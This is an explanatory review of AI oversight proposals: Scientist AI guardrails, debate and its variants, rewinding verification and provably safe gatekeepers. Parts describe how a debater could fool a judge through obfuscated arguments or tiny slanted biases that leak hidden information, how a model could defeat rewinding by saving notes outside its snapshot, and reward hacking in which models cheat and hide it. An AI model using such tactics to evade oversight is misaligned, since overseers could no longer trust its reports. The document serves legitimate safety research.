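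Designers can write H in ordinary language, whereas the judge function that Melo and colleagues need for their halting machines has to be a program. The Predictor can also take several readings of H into account. This helps with harms that nobody can define in code, although the designers still have to choose the right harms.

### A bound on dangerous Predictors

The guardrail relies on the same Predictor whose answers it checks, so a Predictor that underestimates harm also disables its own guardrail. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask how likely training is to produce such a Predictor. Their main result, Theorem 5.26, is

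ν_t{Q : a_H(Q) > A_safe} ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| a_H(Q) | How much Q, behind its guardrail, raises the log-odds of H over its whole deployment, compared with never answering |
| A_safe | The largest such increase that the designers accept; a Predictor above it counts as dangerous |
| ν_t | The probabilities of the different Predictors that training might have produced by step t, given its random starting point and other chance elements |
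| R_shell | The largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training starts |
| C_bad | A limit on how many times larger training can make that share, in any band and at any step |

The loss measures how far a Predictor is from the posterior, and a loss band is a group of Predictors with nearly the same loss. The left side of the inequality is the probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor.

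The proof is short. At any step, the share of dangerous Predictors in a band is at most C_bad times its starting share, and so at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed that limit either. The theorem also assumes that training never reaches a set of Predictors that had zero probability at the start.

The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite. But the bound is reassuring only if C_bad × R_shell is far below 1, and the argument that it is that small is informal.

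The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 safety-critical turns with each. The Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns in the same direction. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They stress that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

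They argue that C_bad should be small because training has no signal that points towards the dangerous Predictors. Training could favour them only by accident, if something it responds to happened to correlate with being dangerous.

### When dangerous errors are less rare

The bound in that example depends heavily on the errors being independent. In a smaller, invented case where 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, the bound rises if the harm needs fewer errors or if one flaw can cause them all.

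| What the harm requires | R_shell | Bound if C_bad = 10 | Bound if C_bad = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten independent errors | 10^−20 | 10^−19 | 10^−14 |
| Three independent errors | 10^−6 | 10^−5 | 1 |
| Ten errors from one flaw, present in 1 Predictor in 1,000 | 10^−3 | 10^−2 | 1,000 |

A bound of 1 or more is uninformative, since no probability exceeds 1. The system may still be safe, but the theorem gives no evidence that it is.

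The last row is worth taking seriously because a neural network uses the same weights to answer every question. The case for the Predictor's accuracy depends on this sharing, which lets the Predictor apply what it has learned from one set of sources to another. A Predictor that misunderstood how kidneys clear drugs could underestimate the danger for thousands of patients at once. Bengio and colleagues reply that broad errors would usually raise the loss and put the Predictor in a different band, and that a misunderstanding is dangerous only if it happens to line up with H. But R_shell is the worst case over all bands, so moving the flawed Predictors to another band doesn't help if they make up a large share of that band.

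An appendix to the paper gives a sharper bound for each band, which in simplified form is

exp(K + ln N − dΨ).

d is roughly the number of questions the Predictor can answer, and Ψ measures how quickly dangerous patterns become rarer as d grows. N is the number of error patterns that would cause the harm, and K measures how strongly the starting distribution and the training features favour them. Bengio and colleagues expect dΨ to be far larger than the other terms because d is extremely large.

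Suppose d is a billion and K + ln N is 50. If Ψ is one in a million, dΨ is 1,000 and the bound is e^−950. If Ψ is one in a hundred million, dΨ is 10 and the bound is e^40, which rules nothing out. According to the appendix, Ψ could become this small if harmful errors lay in directions where the loss hardly changes. The design therefore has to give safety questions a minimum weight in training.

Measuring the two numbers would settle the matter, but neither can be computed directly in practice. Nearly all randomly initialised networks produce nonsense and, unsurprisingly, can't carry out a plan. A useful test would count the dangerous networks among the few that predict as well as a trained model, but nobody could find enough of these accurate networks by drawing at random. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim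 that R_shell is small, though the claim could still be false if the search found none.

The paper offers a simpler argument for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computation, Q approaches the posterior, so the system is safe in the limit if the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. That condition is also an assumption, because answers that are acceptable one at a time may do harm together. With α at 0.5, the guardrail would release ten answers that each added 0.4 to the log-odds of harm. If the effects added up, they would raise a 1% risk to about 36%.

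### What the bound leaves out

The theorem addresses only the danger that the Predictor itself is misaligned. In its announcement of the paper, LawZero (2026) calls the result a formal case resting on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

Safety in this framework doesn't cover isolated honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. Nor does it cover misuse, since someone planning an attack could use accurate predictions. Safety is also judged by the posterior's probabilities. If nothing in the dataset indicates that two drugs react badly together, the posterior will give that harm a low probability and the guardrail will let the answer through. The patient may die, but the Predictor still counts as safe because it matched the posterior. More training on the same data wouldn't correct the mistake, because it would only bring the Predictor closer to that posterior.

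Several other problems are outside the proof:

- Someone might choose the prior or the data so that honest updating led to harmful predictions.
- Attackers might craft questions to mislead the Predictor. Labelling "ignore previous instructions" as something a person wrote should help, but Bengio and colleagues claim only partial protection.
- Several Predictors might interact in ways that the analysis of one does not capture.
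- A scaffold might use the Predictor to run an agent, which could be dangerous even if the Predictor is not.

*AI Safety* (2026) supports separating prediction from the pursuit of outcomes, but places Scientist AI within a wider system with independent verification and operational controls. The list above is a good argument for the wider system.

### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues address the objection that any sufficiently capable system with a persistent goal will seek power, even if its only goal is to predict accurately. They reply that training never rewards a Predictor for changing the world, so it does not favor one that tries to. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-running plan harder to carry out. This reply works well against the worry that training will select for power-seeking, but less well against the worry that a goal will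 arise by accident during training. For that case, they rely on the rarity argument.

The Predictor might also contain information that its answers leave out. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report such information "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer helps by putting reasoning into sentences, which the Predictor then checks for consistency. Bengio and colleagues admit that this solves only part of the problem, because a network may hold information that it can't express in words. A process hidden in this way might produce sensible explanations while lowering its estimates of harm. They again argue that such a pattern would be rare and would raise the loss.

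Other critics may doubt that the distinction between facts and claims works for moral questions. The design does not require settling those questions, because it records "A said that torture is wrong", which is true or false whatever one thinks about ethics. However, the Predictor is not guaranteed to arrive at moral truths, even if there are any.

A more practical objection is that useful AI systems have to search, run experiments and use tools, so a passive predictor would be unable to compete with agents. Bengio and colleagues would put those activities in the scaffold, where people can inspect the goals. The Predictor could use the results as evidence, but the theorem would not cover it if developers trained it on how well its actions turned out. Much recent progress in AI has come from that kind of training. When LawZero launched, TIME described how developers reward models for the series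 of actions that solves a coding or math problem.

### No reported test of a trained Predictor

The 2026 paper reports no experiments, but it proposes some, such as checking whether a Predictor gives consistent answers to rephrased or translated versions of a question, and whether it distinguishes "x is true" from "someone said x". LawZero has published experimental work on existing language models, including a study of whether they recognise noise that researchers add to their internal activity, but that work doesn't test the new design. In *LawZero advances safe-by-design AI with support from NVIDIA*, published on 27 July 2026, LawZero announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker. It said they would be essential to training and evaluating core components at scale, so the system was evidently still in development.

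How soon the method gets a proper test may depend on funding. At the launch, Bengio planned to demonstrate it with open-source models and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero's first funding was $30 million, while TIME said large technology companies had spent roughly $200 billion on AI the year before. Bengio has since told CBS News that LawZero has turned to shorter-term goals. It wants to show that a different kind of training avoids reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn its reward and tries to hide the cheating.

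The full design calls for a Predictor trained from scratch on labelled data, because an ordinary language model has already learned to imitate people. Retraining an existing language model would be much cheaper, and Bengio and colleagues think it could still provide evidence about safety and accuracy. But it would provide little evidence about R_shell in the full design, because training would no longer start from a random network, and the model might already have human-like drives.

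## The case for building stronger supervisors

A Predictor trained from scratch would have to compete with general AI systems whose developers accepted no such limits. Supporters of supervision expect developers to choose an unsafe system if the safe ones are weaker, so they look for a way to train systems of any design. For this reason, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) places no restriction on the structure of the systems being trained.

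Another argument for supervision is that much of what people want can't be written as a specification. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a legal contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, but whether a passage is right depends on how people, and in the worst case a court, would read it.

Supporters also rely on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. When work is too hard for people to judge even once it is finished, a second AI system could point out its flaws, and the first could answer the criticism. A novice can't tell whether a move by a champion Go program is good, but if another copy of the program plays against it to the end, she can count the points and see who won.

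### Debate

Irving and colleagues turned this idea into a game for two AI systems, here called Alice and Bob:

1. Both see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge decides which of them said the most that was true and useful.
5. One side's gain is the other's loss, and training rewards each for winning.

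The two debaters, Alice and Bob, can be copies of one model, which keeps them equally strong. People don't have to judge every debate, because developers can train another model to predict human verdicts. After training, developers can use the debaters' answers without holding a debate.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice now switches to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. The debaters follow one path through a huge tree of possible arguments rather than listing everything there is to say about the three places, and the judge relies on each debater to have made its best arguments.

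The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy and training should find it. Irving and colleagues consider this an empirical claim that could hold for some questions and fail for others. They tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits. Two debating programs took turns revealing pixels to a judge that couldn't see the rest of the picture. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six that the debaters chose. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, though, so the test left out most of what makes lying dangerous.

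### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Counting prime numbers shows how a judge can settle a question without doing the work. There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims there are seven. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven. Since the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

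| Range in dispute | Primes it really contains | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 16 | 6 | 7 | 4 and 3 |
| 9 to 16 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3 and awards the debate to Bob. A debate over the primes up to a billion would need at most 30 rounds, and the judge would do 30 additions and test one number. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false half to point to.

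Disputes about software can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes only the step that calls a library of ready-made code. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that it describes a different version from the one in use. A person can look up the version in a minute without reading the rest of the code. If the hospital's pump software went through such a debate, a programmer might have to check one fact instead of 50,000 lines.

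### What ideal debate can decide

An algorithm is polynomial-time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of its input length n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists usually treat such algorithms as feasible and ones that need 2^n steps as infeasible. To measure the power of debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, which outputs yes or no.

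If H has to answer a question q alone, it can solve only the problems in the class P, which are those that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. If Alice may propose an answer x for H to check, the pair can solve the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. With a debate of many rounds, the answer is yes if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes.

In words, Alice can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make another, and so on until H accepts. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The proof is short because it follows from a textbook theorem that every PSPACE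 problem can be put in this alternating form.

So a judge who can check only simple things could in theory supervise work far beyond her own ability. But the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. To identify the false half in the prime-counting game, Bob needs to know the true counts, which are easy to find up to 16 but impossible in practice to find for 300-digit numbers. The theorem also assumes that the judge applies H without error, and it does not show whether training would produce perfect debaters. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy.

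Human judges are the larger worry. They tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a debater might have to reason from a premise that the judge wrongly rejects. They may also have to judge arguments containing words they don't understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice claims that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Because she has called it the first mistake, she can't switch to an earlier one, and the debate can narrow to a single inference. A judge might see from its form alone that the inference is valid, as with "all gloops are blips, and this is a gloop, so this is a blip". But much human reasoning doesn't have such a form. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them, or finding out which questions they can't judge, and they accept that only experiments can show whether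 people are good enough at judging debates.

### Giving the honest side a feasible job

A dishonest debater might win because the honest one can't do enough computation to expose the lie. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras fixed this with "doubly efficient" debate protocols, in which the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

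In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In cross-examination, the judge can also question fresh copies of Alice that haven't seen the debate. The copies can't coordinate, so an answer invented to suit one question may contradict the answer to another. The amount of human judgement needed doesn't grow with the length of the task.

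Cryptographers have long known how a weak verifier can check the work of a single powerful, untrusted prover, but the classical methods need the exact code of the computation, and no code exists for human judgement. Researchers therefore model the person as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how. The main classical theorems become false when a computation may consult an arbitrary oracle. Debate avoids this problem by having two provers compete.

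People also disagree with each other and with themselves, so the main protocol uses probabilities. Suppose an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods. The system has to estimate how likely a person is to agree that the study has this flaw, say 75%. If its opponent disputes the estimate, human raters look at the study, and the system wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

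The number of human judgements is constant, but it can be large. It depends on K, which measures how far errors in individual judgements can shift the final answer. The protocol sets d = 150K and takes 192d² log 100 samples of the disputed step, which comes to about 20 million human judgements even when K = 1. Proofs of this kind rarely aim for the best constants, so a practical version could probably use far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

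The more basic limitation is that the whole argument has to exist in a form that people could check if they had the time. For the pump software, Alice would have to document why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. This loses much of the appeal of the original game, in which the debaters only had to spell out the disputed part.

### Arguments whose flaw no one can find

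Without a full written argument, debate is open to a trick called an obfuscated argument. Alice splits a false claim into parts, one of which must be wrong, but neither she nor Bob can tell which.

Suppose x is the product of two very large secret primes, and Alice claims that x is itself prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor of x. A quick test shows that x is not prime, so both debaters know that she is wrong. But to win, her opponent Bob has to point to an interval that contains a factor, and finding one could take longer than the age of the universe. This problem arose in experiments with debate, and Beth Barnes described it in 2020.

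The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues replies with a different game, prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true.
3. Alice picks a part for further debate, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this until a part is simple enough for a human to judge. Alice gains if Bob was wrong in the direction she named, and the gain depends on how wrong he was.

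In the example, Bob can give each interval a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice can't exploit the flaw because she doesn't know where the factor is either. She will probably pick an interval that doesn't contain it, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again among ten smaller parts, he will be off by about 1 point. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can find probabilities that Alice can't reliably tell from the truth, using a limited amount of extra computation. That amount includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. The factor is 64 for two parts but about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her claims into very few parts at a time.

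The drawback is that some correct arguments lose, because Bob can always defeat an argument that fails when its parts become slightly less certain. The theorem therefore requires an honest prover to have a stable argument, in which a small doubt about each part adds up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each part with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε.

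Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A critic would have to discredit a quarter of those favourable studies to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. But if an argument has 100 steps that all have to be right, a 1% doubt about each step could leave the conclusion worthless. Code often depends on every step in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover should support it with many overlapping tests, so that no single test is decisive.

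When a correct argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it, which is the safer way to fail. A hospital would lose some good software, but an obfuscated argument wouldn't lead it to install bad software. However, the reward for honesty can be very small. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is now the number of levels of splitting. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, that is about one in four million, while the final round alone can be worth up to 1. Developers might find it hard to train a model on such a weak signal. The theorem also had to be corrected after three researchers found an error in the original definition of stability. They joined the paper for the corrected version in July 2026.

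### Questioning one system and rewinding it

All these protocols need at least one debater that argues for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can count on this, or on the two debaters being equally capable. Two copies of a model might make the same mistake, and then neither would point it out.

Chen and colleagues use a single untrusted prover instead. No such method can work for every task that relies on human judgement, because the result may depend on every judgement being right, and the verifier would then have to check them all. They therefore restrict the tasks, and in one of their two settings the task must be robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small fraction of the judgements change.

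Robustness makes spot checks effective. Suppose a system predicts a million human judgements and combines them into a verdict that could be wrong only if more than 10% of the predictions were wrong. If the verdict is wrong and a person checks 50 predictions at random, the chance of missing every error is less than 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The same 50 checks would be enough for a billion predictions.

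The system must not be able to change its story according to what the verifier asks. Chen and colleagues prevent this with protocols that either make the verifier's work grow with the size of the computation or depend on cryptographic assumptions. In October 2026, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, proposed a simpler way, which takes advantage of the fact that developers control the machine their model runs on:

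1. The model works through the task and fixes a complete record of its work, including the judgements it relied on.
2. The verifier saves a snapshot of the model's state.
3. The verifier asks for one entry in the record.
4. The verifier restores the snapshot, so that the model has no memory of the question, and asks for another entry.
5. The verifier uses the entries to check that the record is consistent, and compares a random sample of the judgements with real ones.

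The model answers each question without knowing about the others, so it can do no better than if it had written everything down in advance. After a one-time preparation for each type of task, the verifier's time depends on the lengths of the question and answer and on how robust the task is. It hardly depends on the amount of work needed to get from the question to the answer. An honest model's work grows only in proportion to the task.

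Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with a classifier of handwritten digits in place of the human. The task was to decide whether most of many partial views of a picture looked like a given digit. With 67 million views, the verifier consulted the classifier about 80 times and finished in roughly an eighth of the time direct computation took. The prover, however, took about 60 times as long as direct computation, and with fewer than about seven million views the verifier was also slower than direct computation. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that for this task the verifier could have looked at about 80 random views without a prover. The experiment therefore measures how much time and how many classifier calls the method needs, but doesn't show that it can supervise anything difficult. In a second test, on an ordinary computation without human judgement, their prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times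 as fast as the prover in Flock, a leading cryptographic proof system.

The guarantee fails if the model can store anything outside the snapshot, because it might then keep its answers consistent by writing a note to a file or sending a message to another machine. Guan and colleagues also assume that saving and restoring use no resources, although each restore would require copying the state of a model that may be very large.

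The robustness requirement rules out even the task Chen and colleagues use to introduce their work, checking that every passage of a contract is correct, because one bad passage changes the verdict. They suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority, but this doesn't help with a contract of 1,000 passages. If 11 people judge each passage, changing six of the 11,000 answers, about 0.05%, is enough to flip the verdict. The verifier would need thousands of spot checks to catch so small a change, more than it would take to judge each passage once. In a debate, an opponent who had found the bad passage could point to it. Debate is better suited to work that a single error can ruin, such as the pump software, and rewinding to conclusions that rest on a large body of evidence.

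### Other ways to strengthen a supervisor

Amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses cooperation instead of competition. A person who can't answer a question may be able to split it into easier ones. To decide whether a dose is safe, she might ask how well the patient's kidneys work, which other drugs he takes and how those drugs interact. An AI system answers these questions, she combines the answers, and developers train the system on the result. The improved system can then help her with harder questions. In theory, amplification can solve the same class of problems as debate, but someone has to think of the right questions, whereas in debate a superhuman opponent can find the weak point and the person only has to recognise it.

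In the same year, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, which applies a similar idea to tasks of any kind. Developers train a reward model to predict people's judgements, then use it to train an AI assistant. The assistant helps people evaluate the next system, which does harder work. One assistant might test the pump software while another compared its limits with the medical literature, and the programmer would use both reports to judge the software. A mistake by an early assistant could distort the evaluation of every later system.

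Weak-to-strong training, which OpenAI's Superalignment team tried in 2023, trains a strong student on a weaker teacher's labels instead of building a better supervisor. The student can outperform its teacher because it may already know how to do the task and only need the labels to identify which task is meant. If 80% of the labels are right and the errors are random, the student can't predict the errors and does best by learning the correct rule. But if the teacher always makes the same mistake, such as overlooking bad kidneys, the student can learn that too. Irving and colleagues observed in 2018 that training on examples can remove only unsystematic errors.

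### What else a debate tells the judge

Even if the right side wins a debate, the judge may also form other beliefs from the evidence presented. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) describes a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so deserves to win. But that debater also wants the judge to conclude that neglected maintenance caused the damage, so it picks evidence that points that way. Everything it says is accurate, so the opponent has no false statement to challenge.

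The original rules of debate offer a partial reply, since the judge can punish a debater whose opponent shows that it was misleading. That works if the opponent can see the slant, but Holland and colleagues prove that a slant can be too small to see at any one step. In doubly efficient debate, Alice reports a probability at each step, and the judge has to tolerate small errors because the check relies on a limited sample. Alice can therefore raise every report by a tiny amount, Δ, if the answer to an unrelated question is yes, and lower it by Δ if the answer is no. For a small enough Δ, her chance of winning changes by little more than one percentage point. Over T steps, the information in the judge's record about the unrelated question grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the record reveals most or all of the answer.

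With K = 1, the theorem covers any Δ below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. At that size, Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps, so the effect matters mainly in very long debates. The theorem also measures only what someone could work out from the record, and a human judge might not notice any of it. Slanted evidence like that in the bridge example is probably more likely to influence people, but it is harder to analyse mathematically.

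Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent object if Alice's reports have drifted in one direction over the last W steps. Random errors tend to cancel out over many steps but a constant bias adds up, so a window of 10,000 steps can expose biases 100 times smaller than a check of one step can. With this test, an honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time when she is right, and one who uses a large enough constant bias wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work, and the guarantee covers only constant biases. Alice could instead alternate between raised and lowered reports, starting with a raised one for yes and a lowered one for no. Her average error would stay near zero, but the record would still contain the answer.

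## The case for checking outputs instead of limiting the system

Some researchers want to put a program, called a gatekeeper, between a powerful AI system and the world. The AI, which may have any design and any goals, submits each piece of work with a proof that it meets a specification, and people use the work only if the gatekeeper confirms the proof. Because the gatekeeper only checks proofs, the AI can't sway it the way a debater can sway a human judge, by choosing which true facts to mention.

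If people check an AI's outputs, they don't have to prove anything about the AI itself. When a large neural network writes 200 lines of software for an infusion pump, the proof only has to cover those 200 lines. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast interview, David Dalrymple compares unsafe AI to uranium, which engineers can use safely once they have built a containment vessel around it. Rice's theorem, which rules out an algorithm that can decide for every program whether it behaves safely, is no obstacle, because a gatekeeper can reject safe work that arrives without a proof.

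### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general framework for this approach in 2024. It has a world model, a specification, and a verifier, which establishes that the output, or the system that produced it, meets the specification according to the world model.

Some specifications, such as "the software never sets a rate above 10 ml an hour", hardly need a world model because they concern only the software's output. A proof that "the pump never harms the patient" would have to start from a description of the pump, the drug and the patient's body, because harm depends on what happens after the software sets the rate.

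The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and it should err on the side of caution where it can't be exact. The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The guarantee may be a proof that covers every case or an upper limit on the probability of harm. A weaker form is an estimate of that limit that is guaranteed to approach the right value with more computing time.

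Developers can build each part more or less rigorously. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would give if they worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
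| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against human-made ones | Ordinary language, which an opaque AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physics | Formal logic in which neural networks recognise human concepts | An automated search for failures that looks only at outputs |
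| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | A search that also looks at internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked at any time |
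| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The three scales are separate, so level 3 in one column does not correspond to level 3 in another. A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Developers can mix levels within one system, for example by modelling its sensors exactly and the people around it loosely.

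On that scale, human judges rank just above having no specification, which would put most debate near the bottom. LawZero's guardrail, in which a Predictor interprets an ordinary description of harm, would probably count as level 2. But the scale measures assurance, not usefulness. A judge can assess a legal contract today even though nobody has a level 6 specification of a good one.

### Keeping a power line within its limit

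Suppose a town gets its electricity through a line that can safely carry 50 megawatts (MW) and has a battery for hours of high demand. An AI system plans how much power the battery should supply in each of the next three hours.

In the engineers' world model, the line supplies whatever demand the battery doesn't meet. The battery starts with 20 megawatt-hours (MWh), and demand stays within a stated range each hour. Their specification is that the line never carries more than 50 MW and the battery never holds less than 2 MWh. To check a plan, the verifier subtracts the battery's output from the highest possible demand.

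| Hour | Demand in the world model (MW) | Battery output in the plan (MW) | Most the line could carry (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 to 48 | 0 | 48 |
| 2 | 52 to 60 | 12 | 48 |
| 3 | 45 to 54 | 5 | 49 |

The battery supplies 17 MWh and has 3 MWh left, so the gatekeeper accepts the plan. It would reject a plan that supplied only 9 MW in the second hour, because the load on the line could then reach 51 MW. These few sums cover infinitely many patterns of demand, and they don't depend on how the AI arrived at its plan. A real grid has far more lines and power stations, so finding a cheap plan for it might take a very capable system, but checking one is much easier.

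If a heatwave pushes demand to 63 MW in the second hour, the line carries 51 MW and overloads, although the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues would include this risk in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably works in the model will work in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε at 0.001 an hour, the three-hour plan is safe with a probability of at least 99.7%. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, the same formula gives about 0.02%, which is too low to be useful. A 99% guarantee for the year would need an ε of about one in a million. The engineers would need evidence, such as records of past demand, to justify such a small number, so the proof still relies on observation.

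Approving work for short periods and updating the demand ranges each time can make the problem easier. If nobody has verified a new plan when the old one runs out, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode.

### A trusted backup for an untrusted controller

Turning off a self-driving car's controller at speed would be dangerous, so the car needs a safe mode to switch to. Control engineers deal with such cases by pairing a controller they can't verify with a simpler one they can, which they call a Simplex architecture. *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme, describes the same arrangement. A main controller does the work, a monitor watches it, a backup takes over if necessary, and engineers certify the combination.

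Take a car that is travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. A neural network drives, and the backup can only brake, at 5 m/s². From a speed v, braking at a rate a, the car needs

v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop. The monitor checks the distance ten times a second. Between two checks, the worst thing the network could do is accelerate, say at 3 m/s². The car would then cover about 2 metres and reach 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 41.2 metres to stop. So if the obstacle is at least 43.3 metres away, the network can safely keep control until the next check. Otherwise the backup brakes. The monitor repeats the calculation with the current speed at every check, so the car always has room to stop, however badly the network drives.

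This proof needs no information about the network's weights, but it assumes good brakes and a dry road. On ice, where the car might slow by only 1 m/s², it would need 200 metres to stop. The proof also assumes that the monitor has the obstacle's correct location, which a self-driving car may get from another neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using different kinds of sensor. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss only one in a million. But thick fog could make both fail at once, and then the calculation would greatly underestimate the risk.

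The monitor in their version also checks whether the world model still fits what the car observes, and switches to the backup before a mismatch becomes dangerous. The backup has a shorter specification than the main system and relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings. The guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, so a monitor makes sense. Critics have asked why a system with a guarantee would need a monitor, and they are right that "guaranteed safe" suggests something stronger.

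Stopping a car is usually safe, but stopping an infusion pump may not be, so the pump's backup might have to keep infusing at the last rate a doctor approved.

### Programs that carry proofs

Software is a good place to start, because many requirements concern only the program itself. Suppose an AI system writes a pump program that must deliver no more than 10 ml in any one session. Every minute the program calculates

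dose = min(request, 10 − total)

and adds the dose to "total", which starts at 0. The AI also submits a proof that the total never exceeds 10:

1. At the start the total is 0, which is below 10.
2. If the total is at most 10 before some minute, the dose is at most 10 − total, so the new total is at most total + (10 − total) = 10.

The limit therefore holds after every minute, whatever the requests were. A checker can confirm both steps without running the program. The proof also covers a long series of small doses, which a limit on single doses would not.

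Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more commercial use, translating old C programs into Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. The world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. The translation would preserve any mistake in the original's logic, but no one would have to define good software from scratch.

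Engineers have already protected real machines this way in HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, using formally verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system. Ammann reports that the components held up against sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. But the work of proving software correct has grown steeply with its size, and AI now produces unproven code very quickly. Ammann cites a test in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that might have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

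AI might also speed up the proofs. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass them with faulty code. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder to cheat, because the code has to be right in every case, not just the tested ones. The model could still exploit a gap in the specification.

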